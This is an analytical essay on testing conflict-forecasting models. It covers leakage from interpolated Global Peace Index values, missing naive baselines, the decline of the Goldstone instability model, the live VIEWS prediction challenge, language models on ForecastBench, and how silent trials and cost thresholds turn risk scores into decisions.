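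The formula for the monthly values includes the next year's score. The first training window ends in February 2014, and its values from April 2013 onward lie on a line to the March 2014 score, which is the first score the model has to predict. Information about that score has therefore leaked into the training data, even though every training month comes before the test.

Belgium's score shows how much this reveals. After the terrorist attack of March 2016, it rose from 1.470 in 2016 to 1.536 in 2017, an increase of 0.066, or 0.0055 a month. The table uses a training window that ends in February 2017 and assumes that the index came out in June, as it did in 2026.

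| Month | Use in the study | "True" value in the study | Latest score an official could look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Training | 1.5250 | 1.470 |
| February 2017 | Training | 1.5305 | 1.470 |
| March 2017 | First month to predict | 1.5360 | 1.470 |

Anyone who saw the January and February values could get the March score exactly right, without reading any news, by adding another 0.0055 to the February value. The same method works in every month except April, when the line changes direction.

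The models could not exploit this fully. The researchers left past GPI values out of the inputs because those values lie on straight lines. Decision trees also rarely predict far beyond the range of their training data. But the Belgian model's training data still included a score of about 1.53 for February 2017, when a real forecaster would have known only the figure of 1.470.

In Yemen, the leak affects when the war appears in the data. The study dates the start of the civil war to September 2014 and gives a rise in the score from 2.735 to 2.84, apparently between March 2014 and March 2015. A straight line between those values reaches 2.779 by August, so the training data for August would contain five-twelfths of that year's deterioration before the war had begun. Voukelatou and colleagues noticed that the rise seems to start six months early, and they treat it as an argument for monthly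 estimates. They also list the straight lines as a limitation, but only because the monthly values are not real measurements.

Interpolation also makes the dataset look much bigger than it is. Seven or eight published scores determine all 72 values in a training window, and the average model uses 87 inputs to fit them. The test period, March 2014 to March 2020, contains only seven published scores for each country. The correlation of 0.88 for the United Kingdom is therefore based on seven real outcomes, although the calculation uses 72 months. Voukelatou acknowledges that the extra values might wrongly increase confidence in the results.

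### How well does "no change" do?

The obvious benchmark for a slow-moving index is a forecast that the score will not change. Neither the preprint's appendix nor the body of the journal article includes this comparison. The researchers compare their methods only with one another. The weakest was ordinary linear regression, with a median error of 39%. A regression with more inputs than months of data can fit its training period perfectly and still be useless for predicting later months, so outperforming it does not show that a method forecasts well.

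The missing benchmark is easy to calculate from scores printed in the study, though its researchers did not make the calculation below. For Belgium, the rule gives 1.470 every month from June 2016, when the 2016 score would have been available, to March 2017. Its error against the study's monthly values grows from 1.1% in June to 4.3% in March and averages 2.7%. For Yemen, the error averages 2.3% from June 2014 to March 2015.

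That is a surprisingly small error for a year in which a civil war began. The news model's one-month error for Yemen was 5.1% with the usual window and 2.6% with the shorter one. The comparison is loose because the model's figures cover a longer period and the score may have moved more in other years. Still, it shows that an error of a few per cent is unimpressive for this index, even in a country entering a war.

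If a country's score changes by 6% over a year, the rule's average error over those ten months is a little under 4%. The news models probably did better than that in some countries, but they also had better information, because their training values ran up to the month before the target and already reflected the next score. A fair baseline would repeat the last of those same values, and its error one month ahead would be about a twelfth of the yearly change.

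The table shows how much a country's score would have to change in a typical year for each version of the rule to do as badly as the news model.

| Country | Model's error, 1 month | Yearly change needed: repeating the last published score | Yearly change needed: repeating the last training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.63% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| United States | 1.20% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Yemen, 36-month window | 2.65% | 4.2% | 32% |
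| Yemen, 72-month window | 5.06% | 8.1% | 61% |

The last column is the strongest evidence against the news model. Belgium's score changed by 4.5% in the year after the attack, and Yemen's by 3.8% in the year its war began. For the United States, 14% would mean a change of about a third of a point every year on a scale from 1 to 5. Copying the previous month's value would almost certainly have been more accurate than the news model for the United States and Yemen, and probably for the United Kingdom too.

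One experiment in the thesis comes close to the missing benchmark. Voukelatou added the country's GPI value from twelve months earlier to the XGBoost models' inputs, and the median error fell from 1.59% to 1.33%. Last year's score therefore contained useful information that dozens of news counts lacked. The thesis doesn't report how well last year's score would have done without the news. The next appendix gives the same two error figures for a different added input but describes the results as almost unchanged, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.

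The researchers could repair the test without collecting any new data. For a forecast made in February 2017, they would train the model only on values up to March 2016, the month of the last score published by then. They would then give it the news for February 2017 and compare its estimate with the 2017 score when that came out. Each country would have only a handful of test results, but 163 countries would provide more than a thousand. The study's errors already grow as forecasts extend from one month ahead to six, and this test would require the model to forecast about eleven months past its last known score.

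### An estimate for six months ahead that needs that month's news

The study describes its estimates as one to six months ahead and says six months is long enough for a policy response. But its explanations of individual estimates suggest that the model used news from the month being estimated. The six-months-ahead estimate for Saudi Arabia in October 2018 came from a model trained on data up to April. The researchers explain that estimate by news about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which happened that October, so it could not have been produced in April.

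The same is true of estimates for 2020. The "three months ahead" estimate for the United States in June depends on news of that month's protests, and the "four months ahead" estimate for the United Kingdom in July uses counts of July's news. The horizons are counted from the end of the training data. Each estimate is a nowcast because it can't be made until news from the month being estimated is available.

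A good monthly nowcast of the GPI could be useful because the official score comes out so late. But it can't warn of a war months in advance. A peacekeeping planner who took "six months ahead" literally would expect half a year's notice and get none.

### A murder that made a country look peaceful

To explain single estimates, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into a contribution from each input. The contributions show how the model produced an estimate, but they are not evidence of what causes peace. They are useful for checking whether a model works for sensible reasons.

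In October 2018, agents killed Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The model's estimate for Saudi Arabia that month was 2.12, its largest underestimate of the score. Two categories, "Cooperate economically" and "Appeal for aid", pushed the estimate towards peace. Voukelatou and colleagues explain that articles about the murder discussed oil markets and economic ties with the United States, while Amnesty International was calling for a UN inquiry. The program apparently counted such reports as cooperation and appeals.

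This explanation of the counts is plausible, but confirming it would require reading the articles behind them, then rerunning the model with both counts at their usual level. The size of the error is hard to interpret because the "true" value for October is a linear interpolation between two March values. The direction of the error is still a concern. An international crisis generates talks, appeals and statements about cooperation, so a model that treats these as signs of peace can produce more peaceful estimates as a crisis grows.

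The American estimate for June 2020 is similarly odd. Protests spread across the country after the murder of George Floyd in late May, but the model estimated a score of 2.30, slightly more peaceful than the last published score of 2.31. The category "Protest violently, riot" lowered the estimate most, so news of riots made the country appear more peaceful. The researchers suggest that protest in the United States helps to improve social and political conditions.

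The index gives little support to that idea. One of its 23 indicators is the likelihood of violent demonstrations, and a higher likelihood worsens a country's score. The researchers pair this indicator with GDELT's riot category. Protests might bring reforms that improve other indicators years later, but the model matches each month's news with the same month's value, so it can't detect delayed effects.

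Coincidence is a simpler explanation. The model's training data run from April 2014 to March 2020, a period that began with large protests in Ferguson and Baltimore. If the American score was lower (more peaceful) in those years than later, the model would associate riots with peace regardless of their effect. The thesis contains a similar pattern for the United Kingdom, where the correlation between the GPI and news of demonstrations was -0.725. The inputs are raw counts, so they also rise whenever GDELT collects more news. Two series that drift in opposite directions for a decade will have a strong negative correlation even if they are unrelated.

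To separate these explanations, the researchers could divide each count by the total amount of news about that country, or compare yearly changes instead of levels. If riot news still predicted a more peaceful score, their explanation would deserve more attention.

Voukelatou and colleagues' explanation of the British estimate for July 2020 is harder to defend. News in the category "Impose administrative sanctions" was well above its usual level, at 3,451 events against a median of 2,590, and it pushed the estimate towards peace. They conclude that the model has learned that restrictions on people are meant to protect them. But its training ended in March 2020, when the pandemic restrictions had barely started. The category also included news about bans on Huawei equipment and junk food advertising. The model receives a single number for the whole category, with no information about the purpose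 of each restriction.

In the same month, slightly fewer reports of strikes and a fall in reports of people intending to meet or negotiate both made the United Kingdom look less peaceful. The researchers suggest that Covid-19 may have displaced other subjects in the news. If so, the score worsened partly because news coverage had shifted.

Yemen is the clearest case of an explanation that doesn't fit the events. The model's largest underestimate in the period examined was for June 2018, when the news data contained 55 reports of telephone discussions, against a usual 14, and 121 reports of military aid, against a usual 72. Part of the increase in military aid reports came from the United States refusing a request for such aid. The researchers call the estimate an error, but also a possible sign of real progress, because UN-brokered talks had led to a pause in the fighting around the port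 of Hudaydah. But the assault on Hudaydah had started that June, and the warring parties did not agree to withdraw until December.

When the same two counts jumped again in November 2018, the estimate did not drop sharply. The researchers interpret this as the model learning from its mistakes. That may be right, but learning that the June estimate was too low required a "true" value for June 2018, which depended on the March 2019 score. That value would not have been available to a model running live in November.

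### When the model is right and the line is wrong

Two of the middling countries offer better evidence for the news counts. Chile's score worsened between March 2019 and March 2020, so the interpolated values rise steadily over that year. The model's estimates did not follow them until October 2019, when mass protests broke out over inequality and metro fares. The estimates therefore match the events more closely than the interpolated values used as the truth.

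In Colombia, the estimates fell in January 2015, when the government said it was ready for a bilateral ceasefire with the FARC rebels, and in September 2016, when the two sides signed a peace accord. They rose in March 2016, when a final agreement was delayed, and in August 2019, when a rebel commander called for a return to arms. The interpolated score moved in the opposite direction in all four months.

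These examples suggest that GDELT sometimes picks up changes that a yearly index smooths over. But the researchers chose the events after seeing the estimates. They also count agreement with the interpolated line as accuracy in some countries and disagreement with it as insight in others. By that standard, almost any estimate can look good. A convincing test would use a list of events and uneventful months chosen beforehand, and check how often the estimate moved in the right direction.

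### What GDELT counts

Some of the strange readings come from the data. GDELT's events are closer to news mentions than to things that happened. In March 2018, five package bombs exploded in the United States, mostly in Austin, Texas. GDELT recorded 1,099 "non-military bombing" events in the country that month, up from 523 the month before.

The categories are also broad. Voukelatou cites a report that one policeman had been murdered in an attack on a patrol near Kosovo. The program filed it under "Use conventional military force", the category it would also use for a battle.

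Wealthy and English-speaking countries dominate GDELT's event counts. On average, GDELT recorded 44,597 events of conventional military force a month in the United States and 1,668 in Yemen, but the United States did not see about 27 times as much fighting. Using a separate model for each country avoids comparing these counts directly, but the models are still sensitive to monthly changes in how much news coverage a country gets.

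The program also seems to put events in the wrong country. The researchers' database query selects events by location, yet the model's most important input for the United States is "Employ aerial weapons", which they say mainly concerns events overseas. American airstrikes abroad should not be in a count of events inside the United States. The mistake may help the model, because the GPI also covers involvement in foreign conflicts, but an official reading the dashboard could not tell what the input actually measures.

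The researchers found no correlation between the amount of news about a country and the accuracy of its model, so a shortage of news does not appear to explain why the model fails for some countries. They still suspect that English-language media represent some countries badly, which the number of reports alone would not reveal. An official therefore cannot assume that an estimate is reliable just because the country receives heavy news coverage.

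### The 2020 estimates against the later score

The interpolation problem does not affect the estimates for the summer of 2020, because training stopped in March 2020 and the researchers had no later score to interpolate towards. These estimates are therefore the closest thing in the study to a live test.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's 2021 index scored the United Kingdom at about 1.66 and the United States at about 2.34. The table draws a line from the 2020 score to the 2021 score, as the study does. Its last two columns show the errors of the model and of a rule that repeats the 2020 score.

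| Estimate | 2020 score | Model's estimate | Value on the line to 2021 | Model's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, July 2020 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| United States, June 2020 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The rule was closer both times, and both of the model's estimates moved in the wrong direction. Two estimates are far too few to judge the model, and the American differences are tiny. The result could also change if the Institute later revised the 2020 scores. But the 2021 index had been out for about half a year when the journal published the article in January 2022, and the same comparison for all 163 countries would have been a much better test than the one in the article.

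### Outcomes that arrive late and then change

Voukelatou and colleagues suggest that future studies could replace the GPI with a monthly index, which would remove the need to interpolate linearly between yearly scores. Monthly counts of deaths or violent events are the natural choice, but they are usually revised after first publication, as with UCDP's candidate data. A model can therefore look accurate against the provisional count and poor against the final one, or the reverse.

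Nowcasting can correct for part of the delay. In the African data that Razakason and colleagues collected, about 51% of one June week's events had arrived by the end of the month. If a later week shows 500 events at the same point after it ended, dividing by 0.51 gives an estimated final total of about 980. A real nowcasting model would use many weeks and give a range, but it also assumes that reports will arrive about as quickly as before.

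That assumption can fail during a war. If fighting cuts communications and only 25% of events have arrived, the true total is 2,000, more than twice the corrected estimate of 980. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, from November 2020 to November 2022, the authorities cut telephone and internet connections for long periods and kept most journalists out. UCDP's annual figures, released in June 2023, put battle deaths in Ethiopia in 2022 at more than 100,000. A forecast might therefore have been too low even if it exceeded the monthly counts available at the time.

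## What happened to accuracy when the future arrived

In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model of political instability that did very well on past data. They belonged to the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency. Other researchers later ran the same model on ten more years of events, which makes it the clearest case of how a model that did well on past data can perform on later events.

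### The Goldstone model and the decade after its test

The model predicts, two years ahead, where civil war, mass killing or regime collapse will begin. It has only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Goldstone and colleagues fitted it by comparing countries where instability began with countries that stayed stable. Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but rival camps fight for control of the state to benefit their own supporters.

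To test the model, they fitted it to earlier years, ranked the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, and checked where the onsets occurred. Of the 21 onsets, 18 were in countries the model had placed in the top fifth. That top fifth held about 30 countries a year, most of which had no onset, but a recall of 86% was impressive for a model with four inputs.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, applied the model to 2005–2014. This time only six of 17 onsets were in the top fifth. The model missed Egypt, Syria and Libya, all autocracies.

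With so few onsets, chance could explain part of the fall. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each result, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Period | Onsets | In the top fifth | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 65% to 95% |
| 2005–2014 | 17 | 6 | 35% | 17% to 59% |

The intervals don't overlap. If the model had been equally good in both decades, a difference this large would occur only about two times in a thousand. The second interval also includes 20%, the recall expected from picking a fifth of the world's countries at random. Random picking would catch six or more of the 17 onsets about one time in ten, so the evidence that the model still did better than chance after 2004 is weak.

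### How long a failure takes to show

An official using the model in 2005 would not have had ten years of results. Suppose the 17 onsets had been spread evenly over the decade and the model had caught them at a steady rate.

| Years of use | Onsets so far | In the top fifth | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 12% to 77% |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 10 | 17 | 6 | 17% to 59% |

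After three years the official would have seen the model catch two onsets and miss three, which is consistent with a model that still catches three in four. After six years the interval still overlaps the one from the original test. Overlap is a cautious standard, though, and directly comparing the two records would have given good reason for concern after about five years, which is longer than most officials stay in one post.

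A milder decline could take much longer to detect. If the model had caught ten of the 17 onsets, its recall would have dropped from 86% to 59%, and even after a decade the official could not have ruled out bad luck.

### Why the model got worse

Two decades are only two data points, so Bowlsby and colleagues also calculated the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks countries by risk, for a series of overlapping ten-year periods. The AUROC varied a lot and peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. Part of the later fall was therefore a return to more typical accuracy after an unusually good decade.

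In a rolling ten-year measure like this, one bad year can look like a long decline because it lowers ten windows in a row. Each value is also imprecise. With 17 onsets among about 1,500 country-years, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab Uprisings, a wave of revolts in autocracies that few people expected, do not fully account for the decline. Without Egypt, Syria and Libya, the model would have caught six of 14 onsets, or 43%, which is still half its earlier recall. Two other models had similar problems. Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model predicts nonviolent uprisings, and Hegre and colleagues' model predicts the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Chenoweth worked on both the uprising model and the study that identified its problems.

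Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Such a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts is called drift. The 1990s brought many new and fragile democracies, so a model that treats factional partial democracies as most at risk of instability would have suited that decade. It would have been much less suited to 2011, when the revolts came in long-lived autocracies.

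Drift is probably not the whole explanation. Goldstone and colleagues developed their model on data from 1955 to 2003. Although they refitted it on earlier years for the test, they had chosen its four inputs after seeing nine of the ten test years. Forecasts of the actual future don't have that advantage. The inputs also change slowly. Infant mortality and regime type in Egypt were much the same in 2009 as in 2005, so they could hardly have indicated that 2011 would be different.

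These explanations call for different remedies. If only the weights of the inputs have changed, refitting the model on recent years should restore its accuracy. If refitting doesn't work, the model needs new inputs. Baillie and colleagues refit their model regularly, using a moving 25-year window. This helps with gradual change but less with sudden change, because a kind of crisis that first appeared last year occurs in only one of the 25 training years.

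### The VIEWS challenge: forecasts filed before the year began

The rerun of the Goldstone model was still a back-test, although a fair one, because nobody had adjusted the model to the new decade. The best recent example of a live test is the VIEWS prediction challenge, whose back-test half was discussed earlier. In June 2024, its 13 research teams submitted forecasts of deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, explains that the organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known.

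Teams could forecast for whole countries, small grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or both. Each forecast was a spread of possible death tolls, which the organisers scored mainly with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where a lower score is better. They planned to give the live year and the six back-test years about equal weight, because Hegre and colleagues expected one year alone to contain too little information to judge a model.

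The most important benchmark in this contest is a rule called Conflictology. It takes the death tolls of the last 12 available months and treats each as equally likely in every future month. If a country had ten months without deaths and two months with 60, the rule gives a five-in-six chance of no deaths and a one-in-six chance of 60. The rule is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. In the country-level back-tests for 2018 to 2023, it scored 49 on average, compared with 57 for always predicting zero and 158 for repeating the last observed month. The organisers added the rule after the teams had started work, so they do not use it as an official standard.

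In February 2025, with more than half of the live year over, PRIO reported that Conflictology, using data that ended in April 2024, was leading at both the country and the grid level. The Observed Markov Model, which sorts countries into states of conflict and estimates the chances of moving between them, was close behind at the country level, as was a Bayesian statistical model by Patrick Brandt. At the grid level, the tree-based models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* came next.

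The March 2026 version of *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* reports that its models ranked first among all contributions at the grid level in the live evaluation. That is a good result, but it does not establish that they beat Conflictology, because Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution. An official should check the benchmark's score on the challenge's public leaderboard before giving weight to a high rank.

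The same models had beaten every simple rule in the back-tests. The table compares their main version with whichever simple rule did best that year. This is a strict comparison because nobody could have known in advance which rule would do best.

| Year | Model's CRPS | Best simple rule's CRPS | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4.1% |
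| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 3.9% |

The advantage almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, the two deadliest years. A few extremely violent months made up most of the score in those years, and neither the model nor the rules predicted them. The researchers use simulated data to argue that small differences in CRPS can reflect real differences in quality, since more than 99% of the cells have no deaths in a given month. That argument is fair for ordinary years but less reassuring for a user who wants warning of the next exceptional war.

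They also found that a model's recent performance did not reliably predict its performance the following year. When they chose between global and regional versions of their models for each region, using one or two past years of results worked less well than using three. They attributed this to how much performance varied from year to year. An official who switched each year to the forecast supplier that did best the year before would have the same problem.

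Conflictology does well while wars continue at their recent intensity and badly when a large one stops. In the 2023 grid-level back-test it scored 0.52, more than twice as bad as predicting zero everywhere, probably because its 12 months included the last big battles in northern Ethiopia before the ceasefire of November 2022. A live year in which several large wars continued would have favoured it. Even so, conflictology only reuses 12 past values, so a supplier whose live forecasts can't beat it has not yet given anyone a reason to pay for them.

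### Newer models that report beating VIEWS

Since the challenge began, researchers have reported that new models outperform the forecasts VIEWS publishes. Only some of these comparisons use forecasts that were made before the outcomes were known for both the new model and VIEWS.

| New forecasts | Period | Made before the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the VIEWS challenge | July 2024 to June 2025 | Yes |
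| ShapeFinder | Four half-years in 2022 and 2023 | No |
| DynAttn | August 2024 to July 2025 | No |

ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, searches for past outbreaks of violence that spread across the map like the current one, and forecasts that events will continue as they did then. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map cells, while ShapeFinder forecast this for eight. The actual number of such cells was seven. VIEWS had spread the previous year's violence over the surrounding area, so an aid agency relying on its forecast would have gone to many places that stayed quiet. However, this is one example from one border region, and ShapeFinder's developer already knew how 2023 had gone.

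*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantially better accuracy than VIEWS at one to twelve months ahead. Its model uses the attention mechanism behind modern language models to weigh recent months, and estimates the chance that deaths will pass a threshold, such as 25 in a country. The test covers almost the same year as the challenge, but the study came out in December 2025, after that year had ended. The paper names VIEWS and four statistical or machine-learning methods as comparisons, but not Conflictology, the rule that led the live contest.

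Their more useful finding may be that recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas contributed most to forecasts a few months ahead, while slow-moving conditions added little. The Goldstone model relied mainly on slow-moving conditions and looked two years ahead. A model that relies on recent violence may be less exposed to the kind of drift that affected the Goldstone model, because it gets new information every month. But such a model forecasts less well in countries that have been peaceful.

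CAST's published accuracy figures are another kind of live record. An official using them should compare CAST's error with the error from predicting that the last four weeks' count will repeat, then redo the comparison some months later, once the late reports are in.

More live evidence is coming. According to PRIO, Canada's defence department and armed forces have launched their own forecasting challenge, with VIEWS as technical partner. Entrants are asked to submit forecasts of deaths with machine-generated explanations.

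### Wars unlike the ones in the records

Drift is gradual, but a model can also fail suddenly when an event has almost no precedent in its training data. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was such an event. Most of these models learn from UCDP records that start in 1989, and for most of the period since then, wars within countries were common but wars between them were rare.

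The challenge's benchmark scores show the size of the shock. One benchmark always predicts zero deaths, so its CRPS equals the average number of deaths per country per month. That score rose from 23 for 2019 to 121 for 2022. Nine of the benchmark's ten largest single errors between 2018 and 2023 came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and six of those nine were in 2022.

In 2022, country-level forecasts based on recent history did worse than predicting zero deaths everywhere. Conflictology scored 124 and the rule that repeats the last observed month scored 131, where lower is better. The best of the four benchmarks scored 120. It drew its forecasts at random from the past 20 years of deaths in all countries, so Ukraine got the same forecast as Switzerland. It did slightly better because it gave every country a small chance of a month with very many deaths, while the rules based on Ukraine's own past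 year gave Ukraine almost none.

The United States publicly warned of the invasion for weeks beforehand, using satellite images of Russian troops near the border and other intelligence. A model whose inputs are past deaths, infant mortality and regime type cannot take account of a troop build-up in a neighbouring country. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, who had run the first VIEWS competition, concluded in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* at the end of 2022 that useful prediction remained daunting, despite great progress in predicting how existing conflicts continue.

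Wars between states have since become harder to dismiss as exceptions. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025, and Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. Both conflicts fell within the challenge's live year, more than a year after the teams' data ended. The war in Iran followed in 2026. New cases will gradually enter the training data, but a handful of wars with very different causes gives a model little to learn from. Officials should treat a low score from this kind of model as no information about the risk of war between states, and rely on intelligence and regional expertise instead.

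### Language models against human forecasters

Language models can read about troop movements, which may give them an advantage in these cases. Because back-tests of these models are prone to contamination, live tests matter even more than for other models. The main live test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute created. According to Epoch AI, it collects probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and compares the models' forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases, including ACLED's.

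When the benchmark started in 2024, human experts clearly beat the best language model. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend in a straight line, it expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026. The models now in use are several generations newer than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how they compare with experts today.

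An overall score is only partly useful to an official concerned with stability, because it combines results on conflict with results on share prices and economic statistics. The ACLED questions are typically about whether a country will have more protests or violence in the coming month than its recent average, which is closer to predicting whether unrest will continue than whether it will begin. Some models also receive the current market price with a market question, so they can match the market by copying it. The fair test is whether they improve on that price. Anyone considering a language model for a watch list should compare its live score on conflict questions alone with the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

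Language models do have one practical advantage: people can check their forecasts quickly. Suppose two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. About 220 questions are then enough to tell the forecasters apart. A benchmark that adds questions continuously can collect that many in months, whereas 220 onsets of the kind Goldstone and colleagues studied would take more than a century to occur.

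### A silent trial

An organisation can run its own live test before relying on a model. In a silent trial, the model produces forecasts on its normal schedule, but nobody uses them for decisions. One person outside the country desks receives the forecasts and stores them, with the model version and the data it used, in dated files that no one can alter.

Before the trial starts, that person and the supplier should agree on the event, the dataset they will use to decide whether it happened, the benchmark and the result that counts as a pass. They should score each forecast twice, first against the early data and then against the final figures. The desk officers write down their own probabilities on the same dates, without seeing the model's. This takes them an hour or so a month, and it is the only way to learn whether the model's forecasts add anything to their own judgment. If the supplier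 changes the model partway through, the trial starts again.

The organisation also has to decide in advance what to do if the model gives an alarming forecast during the trial. A sensible rule would allow the keeper of the files to pass on a warning if the score is above a very high threshold, but require them to record doing so, because that forecast is no longer hidden from decision-makers.

One year of results is enough to identify a bad model, but confirming a good one takes longer. Suppose the imaginary model with 15 warnings among 100 peaceful countries has exactly the right probabilities, with a 20% risk for the countries it warns about and about 2.4% for the others. Its expected Brier score is 0.0435, which is better than the 0.0475 from giving every country the base rate of 5%. But so few onsets happen in a year that the model would still score worse than the base rate in about one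 year out of five. It would typically need five or six years to establish a clear lead.

The trial should therefore also track things that show up sooner than a lead on onsets.

| What to check | What would suggest drift or another fault |
|---|---|
| Number of onsets against the sum of the forecast probabilities | The forecasts add up to five onsets and 11 occur. Chance alone would do this about once in 70 years. |
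| Outcomes outside the model's 90% range | Of 100 forecasts, 20 or more miss the range, when about ten should. |
| Lead over the benchmark, month by month | The lead shrinks steadily, or disappears as soon as the live period begins. |
| What the missed countries have in common | Most misses share a profile that the model rates as safe, as Egypt, Syria and Libya did. |
| The inputs themselves | A source stops updating, changes its definitions, or gives values outside the range in the training data. |
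| The old model against a copy retrained on recent data | The retrained copy does clearly better on months that neither had seen. |

The first two checks assume that outbreaks are independent, which is not true in a regional wave such as the one in 2011. An excess of onsets in one region over a few months is therefore a reason to look more closely before deciding whether to discard the model.

The timing of a decline in accuracy helps to identify its cause. If a model does much worse from the first live month, its back-test was probably faulty because of leakage or too much tuning, and retraining won't fix that. If it starts well and gets worse over several years, it is more likely to be drifting, and retraining may help. If its score falls only when the final data replace the early data, it may have learned to predict which events get reported quickly.

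These checks should continue after the trial, because the Goldstone model would have passed a trial held in its best decade. PRIO and ACLED publish their forecasts, so an official can start by scoring past forecasts against what happened next, without waiting a year for the first result.

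## Turning a risk score into a decision

Even a model that passes a silent trial gives an official only a risk score, and the official must decide what action it justifies. Because onsets of instability are rare, even a model that predicts most of them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

### What a high-risk list is good for

Suppose a model ranks 190 countries by risk every year for ten years and does as well as the Goldstone model did in its best decade, before its accuracy fell, placing 18 of 21 onsets in the top fifth. The top fifth holds 38 countries a year, or 380 country-years over the decade. Eighteen of these have an onset and the other 362 are false alarms, a precision of 4.7%.

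An official who receives the list each January should expect an onset in about two of the 38 countries that year, but cannot tell which two. Only three of the 1,520 country-years outside the top fifth had an onset, so a listed country was about 24 times as likely to have one as an unlisted country. If reviewing a country properly takes two weeks of staff time, reviewing the list takes 76 weeks and covers 86% of the onsets, while reviewing every country takes 380 weeks.

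The list is poor evidence that any particular country will fall into war. If a country stays in the top fifth for five years, with a 4.7% risk of war each year, it has a 79% chance of remaining at peace throughout.

Even models with impressive scores can give mostly false warnings. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that catches almost 90% of civil-war onsets a year ahead but wrongly flags 20% of the other cases. Onsets occur in roughly 2% of country-years, so about 8% of its warnings would be correct. To make half its warnings correct while catching the same share of onsets, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the other cases.

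### When a warning justifies the cost of acting

A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. The usual rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

$$p \times e \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the probability of conflict, *e* is the share of the loss that the action would avert, *L* is the loss if conflict breaks out and *C* is the cost of acting. The action is worth its cost when *p* is above the break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *L*).

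The table applies the rule to a hypothetical conflict that would cause $10 billion of losses. The desk review does not directly prevent any of these losses, but it occasionally leads someone to act sooner.

| Action | Cost | Share of loss averted | Loss averted if conflict was coming | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | $50,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Mediation | $10 million | 2% | $200 million | 5% |
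| Deployment of troops | $1 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion | 40% |

The next table shows the expected gain or loss from each action at four probabilities. The lowest is the risk for a country outside the top fifth in the earlier example, and the second lowest is the risk for a country inside it.

| Probability of conflict | Desk review | Mediation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$30,000 | −$9.6 million | −$995 million |
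| 4.7% | +$420,000 | −$0.6 million | −$883 million |
| 20% | +$1.95 million | +$30 million | −$500 million |
| 50% | +$4.95 million | +$90 million | +$250 million |

A place on the list therefore justifies a review, falls just short of justifying mediation and comes nowhere near justifying a deployment.

Poor calibration can reverse these answers. If a model puts the risk at 50% but conflict follows only 25% of such forecasts, the deployment appears to gain $250 million on average but actually loses $375 million. If the model puts the risk at 3% but conflict follows 8% of such forecasts, mediation appears to lose $4 million on average when it would gain $6 million. The desk review is worthwhile in all of these cases. An organisation that uses scores only to choose which countries to read about can tolerate poor calibration, provided the model ranks countries well.

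Calibration matters most for expensive actions, but it is hardest to check there because very high scores are uncommon. If a model has given a 50% risk 20 times and conflict followed five times, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 11% to 47%. That range includes the deployment's break-even point of 40%, so a decision-maker can't tell from this record whether to deploy.

The other terms can be just as uncertain. If mediation averts 1% of the loss instead of 2%, its break-even probability doubles to 10%. A forecasting model gives no information about how much of the loss an action would avert. Some actions make a conflict worse, and those aren't justified at any probability.

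### Countries with no recent violence

For their hard problem, Mueller and Rauh count a country as peaceful only if it has had no battle deaths for ten years. The monthly risk that deaths resume is close to 40% right after a conflict ends and about 0.2% after ten quiet years. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence.

Mueller and Rauh look for early signs in more than four million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two news aggregators. A topic model, which finds words that often appear together, sorts the text into 30 topics. One contains words like "elect", "opposition" and "vote", and another covers terrorism. For each country and month, the researchers calculate the share of news on each topic and add the time since the last violence. A random forest of 400 decision trees then estimates the risk for the following month.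 The researchers test the method month by month from February 2005 to August 2020, rebuilding the topics each time so that later articles can't affect them.

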